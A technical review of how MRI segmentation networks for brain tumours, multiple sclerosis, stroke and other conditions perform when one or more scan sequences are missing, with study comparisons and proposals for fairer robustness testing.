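Ruffle and colleagues (2023) trained a separate nnU-Net for each of the fifteen subsets of the four sequences, using 1,251 BraTS patients. Whole-tumour Dice was 0.945 with all four images, 0.943 with T1ce and FLAIR, and 0.942 with everything except T1ce. The lowest score was 0.907, for T1 alone. T1 shows oedema poorly, yet the model trained to use it alone scored 0.30 higher than the Munich standard model did with three images. The patients and scoring differed between the two studies, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

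They also tested the models on 50 patients from their own hospital in London, scanned over 15 years on eleven scanners. The models' scores there correlated strongly with their BraTS scores (r = 0.97), so the subsets that did well on BraTS also did well in London. The correlation doesn't show whether the scores were equally high, because it would be the same if every model's score fell by the same amount.

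*Modality redundancy for MRI-based glioblastoma segmentation* (De Sutter, Wuts and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with two types of network, nnU-Net and SwinUNETR. With only T1ce and FLAIR, both types matched their four-image versions on average across the three regions. The nnU-Net did best with T1ce, FLAIR and T1, and adding T2 lowered its accuracy. However, the four-image nnU-Net had a mean Dice of only 0.79, which made it easier to match.

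De Sutter and colleagues raise another caveat that applies to every study using BraTS. The experts who labelled the scans outlined oedema on T2 and checked it against FLAIR, and they defined the enhancing tumour by its brightness on T1ce. A network that receives the image used for labelling can reproduce the label more easily, so part of that image's apparent importance may come from how the experts drew the reference outlines.

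Networks sometimes do better with less information, which is further evidence of mismatch. Eijgelaar and colleagues' network scored higher with both T1 and FLAIR missing than with only FLAIR missing, although removing T1 can't have added information about the tumour. The network may have learned to compare T1 with FLAIR, so that a real T1 beside an empty FLAIR was more misleading than two empty channels. Eijgelaar and colleagues didn't test this.

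*SphereFlow* (2026) generates a missing MRI sequence from the ones that are present. Substituting these synthetic images for the missing ones closed roughly 80% of the gap in segmentation accuracy between incomplete and complete scans. A synthetic FLAIR combines what the other images show with patterns learned from other patients, and adds no new measurement of the patient. If it restores most of the lost accuracy, the remaining images must already have held most of the necessary information.

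### Enhancing tumour without T1ce: measured or guessed?

T1ce should be the exception, because scans taken without the contrast agent can't show where it leaks. So when a standard model fails badly on the enhancing tumour without T1ce, the reason seems to be simply that the information is missing.

An earlier study, *Asymmetric Ensemble of Asymmetric U-Net Models for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2021), supports that view. Its three networks trained on T1, T2 or FLAIR alone each scored exactly 0.112 on the enhancing tumour. The BraTS scoring system gives a Dice of 1 when a patient has no enhancing tumour and the network marks none. Since 0.112 was the share of patients without enhancing tumour, the networks had in effect found none in anyone. The study concluded that only T1ce can reveal enhancing tumour.

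In 2023, Ruffle and colleagues trained one model on T1 alone, which scored 0.756 on the enhancing tumour, and another on T1, T2 and FLAIR, which scored 0.790. By contrast, the standard nnU-Net tested by Kumar and Aggarwal fell from 0.86 to about 0.06 without T1ce. If we combine the two studies, roughly 0.07 of the drop comes from lost information and 0.73 from mismatch. Both teams used BraTS 2021, so their patients overlap, but they trained and tested their models differently, which makes this split much less reliable than the one for FLAIR.

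BraTS 2021 contains untreated gliomas, many of them large and with a typical rim that is bright on T1ce around a centre of dead tissue. A network can learn where such a rim usually lies from the tumour's shape and brightness on the other images. A high Dice score without T1ce then means that the tumour looked typical. The network may do worse on tumours that don't, so the score doesn't show that T1ce is nearly redundant.

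Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues tested this on a much more varied collection in *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025). The 11,089 scans came from ten datasets and included scans of children, patients who had already had surgery, and other tumours such as meningiomas and metastases. The researchers trained nnU-Net to outline the enhancing tumour from T1, T2 and FLAIR, then tested it on 1,109 unseen scans. The mean Dice was 0.574, compared with 0.790 in the earlier study, although it reached 0.824 on the Pennsylvania glioblastoma data.

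The network detected enhancement in 91.5% of the 992 scans that had it, but also marked enhancement in about a quarter of the 117 scans that had none. When it reported no enhancement, it was wrong about half the time, because nearly 90% of the test scans had enhancing tumour. In a follow-up clinic where 30% of scans show enhancement, about 95% of the network's negative results would be correct, according to the study. By the same arithmetic, about 40% of its positive results would be wrong.

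The pattern of failures shows how the network reaches its answers. The team counted 260 failures, meaning false detections or outlines with a Dice below 0.3:

| Cause of failure | Scans |
|---|---|
| Enhancing area smaller than 0.5 mL | 105 |
| Atypical enhancement | 100 |
| Enhancement marked where there was none | 30 |
| Changes after surgery | 17 |
| Child patient | 8 |

Atypical enhancement included faint or incomplete rims, and no enhancement in tumours that would ordinarily enhance. In these patients, the usual link between a tumour's appearance on the other scans and its enhancement doesn't hold. A contrast scan would show this directly, but a network without one can only predict the usual enhancement.

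The prediction is still much better than chance. Eleven experienced radiologists tried to judge from the same three images whether a tumour would enhance. On 564 scans, their majority vote had a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on scans with and without enhancement) of 0.717, compared with 0.833 for the network. The radiologists were at a disadvantage because they normally read enhancement from a contrast scan and had no clinical history here. Still, the result suggests that images taken without contrast contain clues to enhancement that people find hard to use.

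So the network predicts enhancement without measuring it. Ruffle and colleagues propose using the prediction to decide who needs a contrast scan, but consider it too inaccurate to replace one. A missing FLAIR image is less of a problem because T2 responds to the same excess water that makes oedema bright on FLAIR, so the model still has a direct measurement to work from.

### Why training might favour one channel

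The mismatch with the training data explains why a standard model fails when a missing channel is filled with zeros, but some networks fail much worse than others. Without FLAIR, Kumar and Aggarwal's nnU-Net lost about three times as much whole-tumour accuracy as their SwinUNETR. Both networks were trained on the same patients, so they must have learned to use the channels differently.

Nobody can read this off the first layer's weights, because the effect of each weight depends on all the layers after it. Kumar and Aggarwal instead use their blanking tests to calculate each channel's share of the total damage:

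reliance on a channel = drop in Dice without that channel ÷ sum of the drops for all four channels

A particular network's response to a channel of zeros doesn't measure how much information the original channel holds. *Partial Information Decomposition as a Multi-Contrast 3D MRI Selection Strategy* (2026) estimates that information before training, for images alone and in pairs, by how much they tell us about the tumour labels. After training, it measures each channel's contribution to the network's results with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a channel over every combination of the others. T1ce and FLAIR were the most useful pair by both measures. It is therefore sensible for a network to rely on FLAIR as long as FLAIR is always present.

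Research on other kinds of data suggests that training can make this preference too strong. In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) propose that a network comes to depend on whichever input it learns from fastest. Once the network gets most answers right from that input, little error remains to drive learning from the others. They tested networks with one branch for each of two inputs, and measured how much accuracy each branch lost when they cut off information from the other input. In a hand-gesture recognition task, the colour-video branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth information, while the depth branch lost 1% without colour.

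This could apply to FLAIR, where oedema is bright and fluid is dark, so a simple rule based on brightness works early in training. Using T2 takes a more complicated rule, and by the time the network might learn one, it has already removed most of its errors using FLAIR.

*Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a simplified setting, inputs compete during training and the network learns useful features from only some of them. The networks in the proof process each input separately and combine the results at the end, with all the parts trained together. Standard segmentation networks mix all the channels in the first layer, so the proof doesn't cover them.

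*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) examines neurons that respond to features from more than one input as a possible cause. If useful features from one input share a neuron with noise from another, the network can't strengthen the features without also letting in the noise. It may then perform better by suppressing the noisy input altogether, including its useful information. The paper derives a minimum proportion of shared neurons, which is 1 − 1/m for m inputs with representations of equal size, or 50% for two inputs and 75% for four. The experiments used hospital records and a dataset of spoken and written digits, and did not test segmentation.

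Wang and colleagues' study is the closest to this problem because it used BraTS 2018. They trained a network on different subsets of the four images and examined the gradients, which are the changes to the network's weights that would reduce its error on each subset. The gradients often pointed in conflicting directions and differed greatly in size. Training adds them together, so the largest gradient has the most influence on how the weights change.

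Suppose a network has two weights. The gradient from one subset would change them by (10, 0), and the gradient from another by (−1, 1). Their sum, (9, 1), helps the first subset but moves the weights in the wrong direction for the second. The method removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other, which leaves (5, 5) and (0, 1). The new sum, (5, 6), helps both subsets.

These conflicts arise only when a network trains on several subsets, so they can't explain how a standard model, trained only on complete scans, came to depend on FLAIR. They may explain why networks built for missing images still favour some channels.

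The existing tests on segmentation networks don't show whether greedy learning is to blame either. If a network had learned to use FLAIR and ignore T2, blanking T2 should have almost no effect on its accuracy. But Eijgelaar and colleagues' network became much less accurate without T2, so it was using that image as well. The Munich study blanked only FLAIR, so it didn't test whether its network ignored the other images.

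A network can also fail without favouring any channel. With equal weights (0.6 × T2 + 0.6 × FLAIR) and the same threshold of 1, the illustrative filter detects the oedema when both images are present (total 2.10) but misses it when FLAIR is zero (total 0.90). To avoid this failure, the filter would need training on examples without FLAIR, which modality dropout provides.

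## Does the same failure appear in other diseases and kinds of scan?

The same failure probably appears in other diseases and kinds of scan, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In adult glioma, a standard model's whole-tumour Dice score fell by 0.35 without FLAIR, while a dedicated model's fell by only 0.02. That comparison requires blanking a channel in a model trained only on complete scans. The main studies in other diseases instead used models trained for the reduced inputs, either with a separate model for each subset or with modality dropout. They therefore measure how much information is lost when an image is missing, but give little evidence of how badly a standard model would fail.

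Segmentation models for multiple sclerosis fail because of the same mismatch with the training data as models for gliomas, according to Lee, Wong and So (2026) in *Multi-scale Gaussian product-of-experts for missing sequence multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*. Any standard model that mixes its channels in the first layer is at risk, whatever it segments. But the amount of information left in the remaining images varies a great deal between diseases.

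### Brain metastases and children's brain tumours

One team trained seven 3D U-Nets to segment brain metastases, each on a different set of sequences, using 239 patients from two centres, and tested them on 94 patients from four others. The model that used only T1ce did best on the metastases, with a median Dice of 0.96. The model with only T1 scored 0.70, and the one with only FLAIR scored 0.72. FLAIR helped with the oedema around the metastases, where the three models with both T1ce and FLAIR reached 0.93 and the other four scored between 0.81 and 0.89.

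Losing T1ce therefore harms a metastasis program more than losing any other image. The team didn't train a model on T1, T2 and FLAIR together, so the drop when only T1ce is missing might be smaller than the gap between 0.96 and 0.72.

The model that scored 0.96 was built for one image. Eijgelaar and colleagues' four-channel glioma network failed when given only T1ce, so the 0.96 doesn't mean that a hospital can run a four-channel program on that image alone.

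Piffer, Buchner and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency in pediatric brain tumor segmentation*, did a similar experiment at the children's hospital in Zurich. They trained a separate nnU-Net for each of 13 sets of sequences on 121 children and tested them on 53 others. Without FLAIR, the whole-tumour Dice was 0.84, against 0.85 with the full protocol. The Dice for enhancing tumour fell from 0.75 to 0.69, which is surprising because T1ce was still present. Scores for that region varied widely between children, so the difference may be due to chance.

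Tumours in children often have little or no surrounding oedema, so the Zurich team outlined the area that was bright on T2 instead. This is probably why FLAIR matters less in these patients. Leaving out T1ce also made almost no difference to segmentation of the whole tumour, although the model still needs it to segment the enhancing part.

Piffer and colleagues also tested a model that had ranked first in the children's BraTS challenge. Every child had all four sequences, yet the model missed much of the tumour and often marked the fluid-filled ventricles instead. Such an outline therefore doesn't prove that an image was absent, because a change of patients, scanners or labelling rules can produce one much like those that follow a missing channel.

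### Multiple sclerosis and white matter lesions without FLAIR

Multiple sclerosis leaves many small lesions in the brain, most of them easy to see on FLAIR. *FLAMeS* reports that nearly all automated tools for outlining these lesions require both FLAIR and T1. But in *Pseudo-RGB Slice Stacking in 2D ResUNet for High-Sensitivity Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Segmentation*, a network using only FLAIR reached a Dice of 0.713, and adding T1 or T2 didn't improve it.

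Addison, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Agnostic Input Channels Enable Segmentation of Brain lesions in Multimodal MRI*, provide a useful comparison between diseases. They trained one network on five collections of brain scans with FLAIR, then trained it again without FLAIR. Both versions used modality dropout. Three of the collections with FLAIR images appeared in both rounds:

| Disease | Trained and tested with FLAIR | Trained and tested without FLAIR | Loss |
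|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.708 | 0.599 | 0.109 |
| Brain tumours | 0.913 | 0.882 | 0.031 |
| Traumatic brain injury | 0.588 | 0.573 | 0.015 |

The loss for tumours is close to the dedicated model's loss of 0.02 in Munich. The loss for multiple sclerosis was more than three times as large, so more of the information about these lesions seems to be in FLAIR alone. The comparison includes only 15 multiple sclerosis test patients, and the team swapped one of the five collections between rounds.

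The swap matters more for white matter hyperintensities, bright patches that often come from disease of the brain's small vessels. The Dice score for these patches fell from 0.756 to 0.279 without FLAIR, but the second network had also never trained on that collection, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from the missing FLAIR.

A cleaner estimate comes from *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation* (Phitidis, Whiteley and colleagues, 2026), an Edinburgh study of 206 patients with white matter hyperintensities, stroke lesions or both. Each patient had T1, T2, FLAIR and diffusion-weighted imaging (DWI), which shows how freely water moves through tissue. The team trained a dedicated model for each of the fifteen subsets of these four scan types, as well as a U-Net with modality dropout, and tested them on 62 patients.

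| Images available | White matter, dedicated | White matter, dropout | Stroke, dedicated | Stroke, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.663 | 0.654 | 0.472 | 0.474 |
| No FLAIR | 0.601 | 0.582 | 0.429 | 0.396 |
| No DWI | 0.670 | 0.652 | 0.491 | 0.477 |
| FLAIR only | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.404 | 0.375 |
| T1 only | 0.549 | 0.522 | 0.333 | 0.272 |

For white matter, FLAIR alone did as well as all four images, and the dedicated model scored 0.06 lower without it. Even the T1-only model reached 0.549, far above the 0.279 in Addison and colleagues' experiment, where T1 was also the only image left. The patients differed, but the gap suggests that unfamiliar data caused much of the drop in Addison's experiment. Phitidis and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in the table mean little.

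Averaging scores by the number of missing sequences obscures this dependence on FLAIR. Lee and colleagues tested four networks on 38 multiple sclerosis patients with five sequences each, after exposing the networks to missing sequences in training. Their own network's average score was 0.754 with all five sequences, 0.739 with one missing and 0.668 with three missing. The average for HeMIS, an older design, fell from 0.707 with all five to 0.369 with three missing, so exposure to missing sequences in training doesn't guarantee a good result. The averages for missing sequences combine cases that kept FLAIR with cases that lost it, so a clinic that lacks only FLAIR can't assume that the average for one missing sequence applies to its scans.

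### In stroke, the answer depends on the age of the lesion

In the Edinburgh study, removing DWI did not worsen the segmentations. Relying on that result in an emergency department would be dangerous, because the study's patients had subacute or chronic strokes. DWI is most useful in the acute stage, when the blocked blood supply has just restricted the movement of water in the tissue.

Acute stroke programs rely on DWI and the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), a map calculated from the diffusion scan. Brzus, Griffis and colleagues (2026), in *A clinical neuroimaging platform for rapid, automated lesion detection*, trained a network on these two images from 700 patients. Adding T1, T2 or FLAIR did not significantly improve its results. DeepISLES, which combines leading entries from a stroke segmentation challenge, has a version for patients without FLAIR. *ISLA* (2026) describes this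 version as running a single model on DWI and ADC.

Segmentation is much less accurate without the diffusion images. In *LARGO*, Vyncke, Ashtari and Pižurica (2026) trained a network on 250 patients from the ISLES 2022 stroke collection to handle every subset of DWI, ADC and FLAIR. It scored 0.411 with FLAIR alone. On the same collection, the version of Addison and colleagues' network trained without FLAIR scored 0.746 using DWI and ADC. The gap of about 0.33 is only a rough estimate because the networks and test patients differed. But both networks had trained for incomplete input, so the lower score more likely reflects lost information than unfamiliarity with missing channels.

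A second collection in Addison and colleagues' study supports the idea that the lesion's age matters. It contains 28 patients with subacute strokes, and neither round of training included it. The network scored 0.563 with FLAIR but no DWI, and 0.363 with DWI but no FLAIR. FLAIR was the more valuable image in these later strokes, as it was in Edinburgh. A hospital that validates a program on old strokes therefore can't assume that the same channel will be dispensable in new ones.

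The effect of losing only one of the two diffusion images is less clear. With ADC alone, Vyncke and colleagues' network scored 0.425. *Comparison of lesion segmentation performance in diffusion-weighted imaging and apparent diffusion coefficient* reports 0.837 for a U-Net trained only on ADC and 0.921 for one trained only on DWI. A dedicated model may extract more from ADC than a network that has to handle seven subsets of the inputs, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 0.41. The patients and image preparation probably differed too.

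### Blank images that the software counts as present

Phitidis and colleagues also ran the test closest to a silent failure. Many networks built for missing images need a list of the available channels so that they can ignore the rest. The team set every voxel in an image to zero except one in a corner, and still listed the image as available. This imitates an empty file that passes a simple check for missing data.

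U-HeMIS, one of the networks tested, is a version of HeMIS that processes each image separately and then combines the results using their mean and variance. With T1 and T2 available and FLAIR and DWI correctly marked as missing, it scored 0.403 on stroke lesions. When the blank FLAIR and DWI images were wrongly marked as available, the score fell to 0.119. The images contained the same information in both cases, so the entire drop came from how the network processed the blanks.

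The score for white matter lesions fell only slightly, from 0.574 to 0.559. As with the glioma regions, one part of the output failed while another still looked normal.

Blank images didn't always make the model fail. When FLAIR was real and the other three images were blank, U-HeMIS scored 0.383 on stroke with a correct list and 0.391 with a wrong one. A blank FLAIR with three real images lowered the stroke score by less than 0.01. The collapse occurred only with a particular combination of blank images, so testing one blank channel at a time would have missed it.

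The dropout-trained U-Net was steadier on stroke, scoring 0.337 with a correct list and 0.336 with a wrong one. The wrong list changed little because this network receives an array of zeros for a missing image anyway. A third network, which learns how much weight to give each image, dropped from 0.392 to 0.389. U-HeMIS failed even though all three networks were trained on badly corrupted images, which standard models are not.

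### Prostate MRI, PET/CT and other scans

Prostate segmentation models usually combine T2 with DWI and ADC images. In *Destructive augmentations for prostate lesion segmentation on heterogeneous biparametric MRI data* (2026), Heintz, Saluja and colleagues assembled 1,579 training cases from five collections, all with these three images. They distorted the images heavily during training but didn't test the network with one removed. Diffusion images are the main concern because, according to *Diffusion MRI preprocessing affects ADC estimation and automatic PI-RADS v2.1 classification* (2026), they are critical for scoring prostate lesions and prone to artefacts.

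A failure might also be hard to recognise in prostate scans. Even on complete scans, Heintz and colleagues' final network had a mean Dice of 0.422 and found 68% of the lesions, and half of the lesions it marked were false positives. If a missing channel made it miss a few more lesions, the result would look like its ordinary performance.

Some hospitals also take a series of prostate images after injecting contrast, and others don't. Heintz and colleagues' network doesn't use that series, so leaving it out can't affect the result. A standard model trained with the series would have an empty channel for every patient at a hospital that skips it.

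For head and neck cancer, many programs combine CT with PET, which shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer. *HERMES* (2026) describes a program that, before segmentation, uses PET to find the area of high uptake and crops both scans around it. Strong entries in earlier editions of the same challenge also did this. A blank PET image has no such area, so the program might stop with an error, which would at least be visible, or crop the wrong part of the body and continue. If it continued, even a network that can segment the tumour from CT alone could still fail, because the tumour might lie outside the crop.

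Standard models for liver CT and heart MRI could fail in the same way. Liver CT can combine several phases, which are scans taken at different times after a contrast injection, and heart MRI can combine several sequences. Phitidis and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues simulated incomplete heart MRI data in 2024.

In the table, "untested" means none of the studies named above measured the result. The scores are Dice scores. "Trained for the gap" includes dedicated models and models trained with modality dropout.

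| Target | Missing channel | Drop in a standard model | Does a model trained for the gap recover the accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain metastases | T1ce | Untested | Not from one other image: 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.96 with T1ce |
| Children's brain tumours, whole tumour | FLAIR | Untested | Yes: 0.84, against 0.85 |
| Multiple sclerosis | FLAIR | Untested | Partly: 0.599, against 0.708 |
| White matter hyperintensities | FLAIR | Untested | Mostly: 0.601, against 0.663 |
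| Subacute or chronic stroke | FLAIR | Untested | Mostly: 0.429, against 0.472 |
| Subacute or chronic stroke | DWI | Untested | Yes: 0.491, against 0.472 |
| Acute stroke | DWI and ADC | Untested | No: about 0.41 from FLAIR, against 0.75 from DWI and ADC |
| Prostate lesions | DWI and ADC | Untested | Untested |
| Head and neck tumours | PET | Untested | Untested |
| Liver CT and heart MRI | Not covered here | Not covered here | Not covered here |

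## How should a model be tested for missing channels?

The usual test starts with patients whose scans include every channel. Researchers blank one or more channels, run the model again, and score the new outline against the same expert outline. With M channels, 2^M − 1 subsets contain at least one channel, which makes 7 subsets for three channels, 15 for four and 31 for five. A full test runs the model on every subset for every patient.

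The 2016 HeMIS paper tested its model on all fifteen subsets of the brain tumour sequences. *Robust Multimodal Brain Tumor Segmentation via Feature Disentanglement and Gated Fusion* (Chen, Dou and colleagues, 2020) used the same division of patients to compare its own network directly with HeMIS.

Studies blank a channel in different ways. Chen and colleagues' network has a separate branch for each image, and they switched off the missing image's branch in their test. A standard model needs a filler in place of the missing image. A test for a particular hospital should use the same filler as the hospital's software and insert it at the same processing step.

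### Fifteen scores from one model

Nguyen and colleagues published a full set of scores in *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities*. Their diffusion model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an outline, guided by the available images. It draws five outlines for each patient and averages them. Unlike a standard model, it was trained on examples that each contained one of the fifteen subsets, chosen at random with equal probability.

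The team drew on 2,601 studies from BraTS 2023 and 2024, but the scores come from the 260 that it set aside for testing. The only target was the whole tumour. In this table, each row pairs the scores with and without FLAIR for the same other images:

| Other images available | Dice with FLAIR | Dice without FLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| T1, T1ce and T2 | 0.955 | 0.766 |
| T1ce and T2 | 0.922 | 0.630 |
| T1 and T2 | 0.914 | 0.681 |
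| T1 and T1ce | 0.889 | 0.646 |
| T2 | 0.919 | 0.578 |
| T1ce | 0.890 | 0.281 |
| T1 | 0.880 | 0.355 |
| None | 0.904 | – |

Every subset with FLAIR scored at least 0.880, while those without it scored at most 0.766. FLAIR alone did better than the other three images together, so the number of missing images is a poor predictor of this model's performance.

The scores are too high to compare with results on whole scans. Before running the model, the team cropped each scan to a cube 128 voxels wide, centred on the expert's outline. The model therefore never had to find the tumour, and it couldn't mark healthy tissue on the far side of the head. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this. A useful control would be a program that draws the same ball in the middle of every crop, since it would overlap many tumours without using the image.

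Another problem with the score on complete scans is that the team chose how many outlines to average by trying different numbers on the test patients. A single outline scored 0.834, while averages of five to twelve outlines scored between 0.912 and 0.955, with no trend. The team published the highest of these scores, 0.955, which came from averaging five. In a fair test, the team would have chosen the number beforehand, using other patients.

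Nguyen and colleagues' model had the highest score of four networks in eight of the fifteen subsets, but only one of those leads is larger than the random fluctuation, which they put at about 0.02. That lead was on complete scans, where their model scored 0.955 and UniME, another network built for missing images, scored 0.933. Even that lead might have disappeared with a different number of outlines. They also describe their model as ahead wherever FLAIR is present, but in their own table UniME is ahead in three of those eight subsets.

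### How averages hide a failure

The mean of the fifteen scores is 0.747. The eight subsets with FLAIR average 0.909 and the seven without it average 0.562, so the overall mean is not typical of either group.

Many papers report only one average for each number of missing images. *Beyond Instance-Level Self-Supervision in 3D Multi-Modal Medical Imaging* (Pan, Mei and colleagues, 2026) does this for several networks on BraTS 2018. Its own network had a Dice score of 0.753 for the enhancing tumour with all four images and an average of 0.694 with one missing, which looks like a small drop.

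But the standard deviation across the four subsets with one image missing was 0.112. Scores of 0.750 on three subsets and 0.526 on the other would give that mean and standard deviation. Since 0.750 is almost the score on complete scans, most likely three of the images hardly matter for this region, and losing the fourth, presumably T1ce, lowers the score by more than 0.2. For the whole tumour, the standard deviation was only 0.011, so the average is a fair summary.

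The same calculation can reverse a ranking. These are the results for enhancing tumour with one image missing, for Pan and colleagues' network and two of its rivals:

| Network | Mean Dice | Standard deviation | Estimated Dice for the worst subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| mmFormer | 0.715 | 0.159 | 0.48 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.694 | 0.112 | 0.53 |
| PUIR | 0.644 | 0.066 | 0.55 |

Each estimate is the lowest score the worst subset could have, calculated by assuming that the other three subsets all scored the same. If the estimates are roughly right, the network with the best average is the worst choice for a patient without T1ce. Publishing the four scores beside the average would make the estimates unnecessary.

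### Weighting the scores by how often images are missing

A plain mean of the scores for the fifteen subsets also gives the T1-only score the same weight as the score with all four channels. A clinic would get a more realistic average by weighting each score by the share of its patients who have that subset.

Suppose 70% of patients have all four images, 15% lack FLAIR and 15% lack T1ce. With Nguyen and colleagues' scores, the average is:

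0.70 × 0.955 + 0.15 × 0.766 + 0.15 × 0.914 = 0.92

About one patient in seven belongs to a group whose average is 0.77, yet a manager who saw only the weighted average of 0.92 would probably be satisfied. The weighted average estimates the overall quality of the clinic's outlines, but it can't show whether a particular group of patients is safe.

If nobody has counted the subsets, a formula can supply approximate weights. Liao, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures*, worked on simulated driving scenes, where programs label the road, cars and pedestrians using a colour camera and three other sensors. They assume that each of n channels fails independently with the same probability p. The probability of one particular subset with k channels missing is then:

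p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The expected score is the average of the subsets' scores, weighted by each subset's probability. The average excludes the case with no channels, so the remaining probabilities add up to 1 − p^n, slightly less than 1, and the weighted sum is divided by that amount.

With four images and p = 0.1, about 66% of patients have everything and about 7% lack FLAIR alone. Applying the formula to the scores of the two leading networks in the Hanoi comparison gives:

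| Chance that each image is missing | Nguyen and colleagues' model | UniME |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.938 | 0.920 |
| 10% | 0.921 | 0.906 |
| 20% | 0.883 | 0.874 |
| 50% | 0.747 | 0.754 |

The last row equals the plain mean, because at p = 0.5 every subset is equally likely. Quoting a plain mean therefore amounts to describing a hospital that loses half of its images. UniME leads at that rate but trails at the lower rates, where complete scans carry more weight. This reversal depends on the Hanoi model's doubtful score of 0.955 on complete scans. If that score were 0.912, the bottom of its range, UniME would lead in every row.

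Liao and colleagues saw similar changes among the five driving models they compared. MAGIC had the best plain average, MAGIC++ was best at failure rates of 20% and 10%, and StitchFusion was best at 5%. Which model is most robust therefore depends on how often the channels are assumed to fail.

### Real gaps are neither equal nor independent

Hospitals don't lose all their sequences equally often. *DMAF-Net* (2025) criticises existing methods of balancing the channels during training for mostly assuming that every channel is missing at the same rate. *MissBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that recognise emotions from several kinds of data, gives each channel its own missing rate. With unequal rates, the formula for each subset becomes the product of the missing channels' rates and one minus the rate of each channel that is present.

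Among Pemberton and colleagues' 480 hospital patients, 43% were missing T1, 39% were missing T2 and 4% were missing FLAIR. None were missing T1ce, because the study required it. At these rates, only about a third of patients would have complete scans, but the Hanoi model's expected score is still 0.91 because the channels most often missing are the ones whose absence lowers its score least.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If T1 and T2 went missing independently at those rates, about 79 of the 480 patients would lack both. But at the hospital where 99 of the 104 patients with low-grade glioma had no T1 and 99 had no T2, at least 94 lacked both.

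Counting how often each combination of images occurs is better than multiplying the rates for individual images. A hospital can list its last few hundred eligible patients, record which images each one had, and use the share of patients with each combination as its weight. It should count each type of tumour separately if the protocols differ.

### Worst cases and separate regions

A test should report both the weighted average and the score on the worst subset of channels that the clinic expects to encounter. If the program outlines tumours on surgical navigation scans, for which a hospital may acquire only T1ce, that score is 0.281 in the Hanoi table. If the clinic never runs the program on such scans, the worst relevant subset might be the one without FLAIR, which scores 0.766.

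Each tumour region needs its own score. In Chen and colleagues' test, the whole-tumour Dice was 0.891 both with all four images and without T1ce, while the enhancing-tumour Dice fell from 0.791 to 0.430. Nguyen and colleagues tested only the whole tumour, so their score of 0.914 without T1ce doesn't show how well their model segments the enhancing tumour. In the worked example above, the model seems to work well for the 15% of patients without T1ce only because the score leaves out the region that depends on T1ce.

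A test should also judge how much scores vary between patients against a fixed standard. Pemberton and colleagues used a common statistical rule that counts a score as an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) beyond that middle half. Their nnU-Net had 2.53% outliers on the tumour core, from which they conclude that the results were acceptable in 97.47% of patients.

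A low number of outliers doesn't mean the outlines are good, because the outlier rule compares each patient with the rest of the group. When many outlines are bad, the middle half of the scores widens and fewer outlines count as outliers. In the Munich experiment, the middle half of the whole-tumour scores without FLAIR ran from 0.457 to 0.719, so an outline would have had to score below 0.064 to count as an outlier. The share of patients whose outlines scored below a limit chosen in advance, such as 0.7, would have shown the failure.

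### Volumes can look right when outlines are wrong

Doctors often use the tumour's volume, so a test should also compare the predicted and reference volumes. The standard method, Bland–Altman analysis, subtracts the reference volume from the predicted one for each patient and then calculates:

- Bias = the mean of the differences
- Limits of agreement = bias ± 1.96 × the standard deviation of the differences

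The limits of agreement show large errors that cancel out between patients. In Öchsner and colleagues' test with FLAIR present, TumorSynth had a bias of 0.04 mL, but its limits of agreement were about −25 to +26 mL.

Neither figure shows errors that cancel within one patient, such as 10 mL of missed tumour offset by 10 mL of healthy brain wrongly marked as tumour. Detecting those errors requires comparing the outlines themselves, using Dice and HD95.

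### A yardstick for each subset

Testers should compare a low score on any subset of channels with the score of a dedicated model trained on that subset, as in the Munich test without FLAIR. For example, the Hanoi model scored 0.281 with T1ce alone, which Nguyen and colleagues consider expected because T1ce shows the enhancing rim but carries little information about the outer boundary.

Other results make that explanation doubtful. Ruffle and colleagues trained a dedicated nnU-Net on T1ce alone, and it scored 0.908 on the whole tumour without a crop around the expert's outline. Chen and colleagues' network, which handles all fifteen subsets as the Hanoi model does, reached 0.719. The studies used different editions of BraTS, and the 2024 collection includes patients scanned after treatment, whose scans are harder to segment. But the Hanoi model did very well on the same patients when it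 had FLAIR, so most of its drop in score with T1ce alone probably comes from the model and its training.

Comparing the model only with others built for missing images would not have revealed this. With T1ce alone, the three other models in the Hanoi comparison scored between 0.223 and 0.329, so the model's score of 0.281 would have looked normal.

Training fifteen dedicated models takes a lot of computing time. Ruffle and colleagues needed about three and a half days for each model, and just over 13 days for 30 models on a machine with eight graphics processors. A hospital or manufacturer could train dedicated models only for the two or three subsets it expects most often.

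### No significant difference does not mean no difference

Making a model robust to missing channels could reduce its accuracy on complete scans, which may be most of the scans it receives. Researchers often check for this with an ordinary significance test and report no difference. But a small study can miss a large difference, so this result is weak evidence that the robust and standard models perform equally well.

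An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two models differ by a meaningful amount. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the new model is worse by more than the margin and the other to rule out that it is better by more than that. They can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. With few patients or widely scattered scores, the result will usually be inconclusive.

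Testers should justify the margin and choose it before seeing the results, since otherwise they could pick one that gives the result they want. Öchsner and colleagues chose 0.015 because it is small compared with the disagreement between experts who outline the same glioma by hand.

Pemberton and colleagues' study shows what can go wrong without such a test. They trained three networks with channels blanked at random, then compared patients who had complete scans with patients who were actually missing an image. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that missing sequences did not affect performance.

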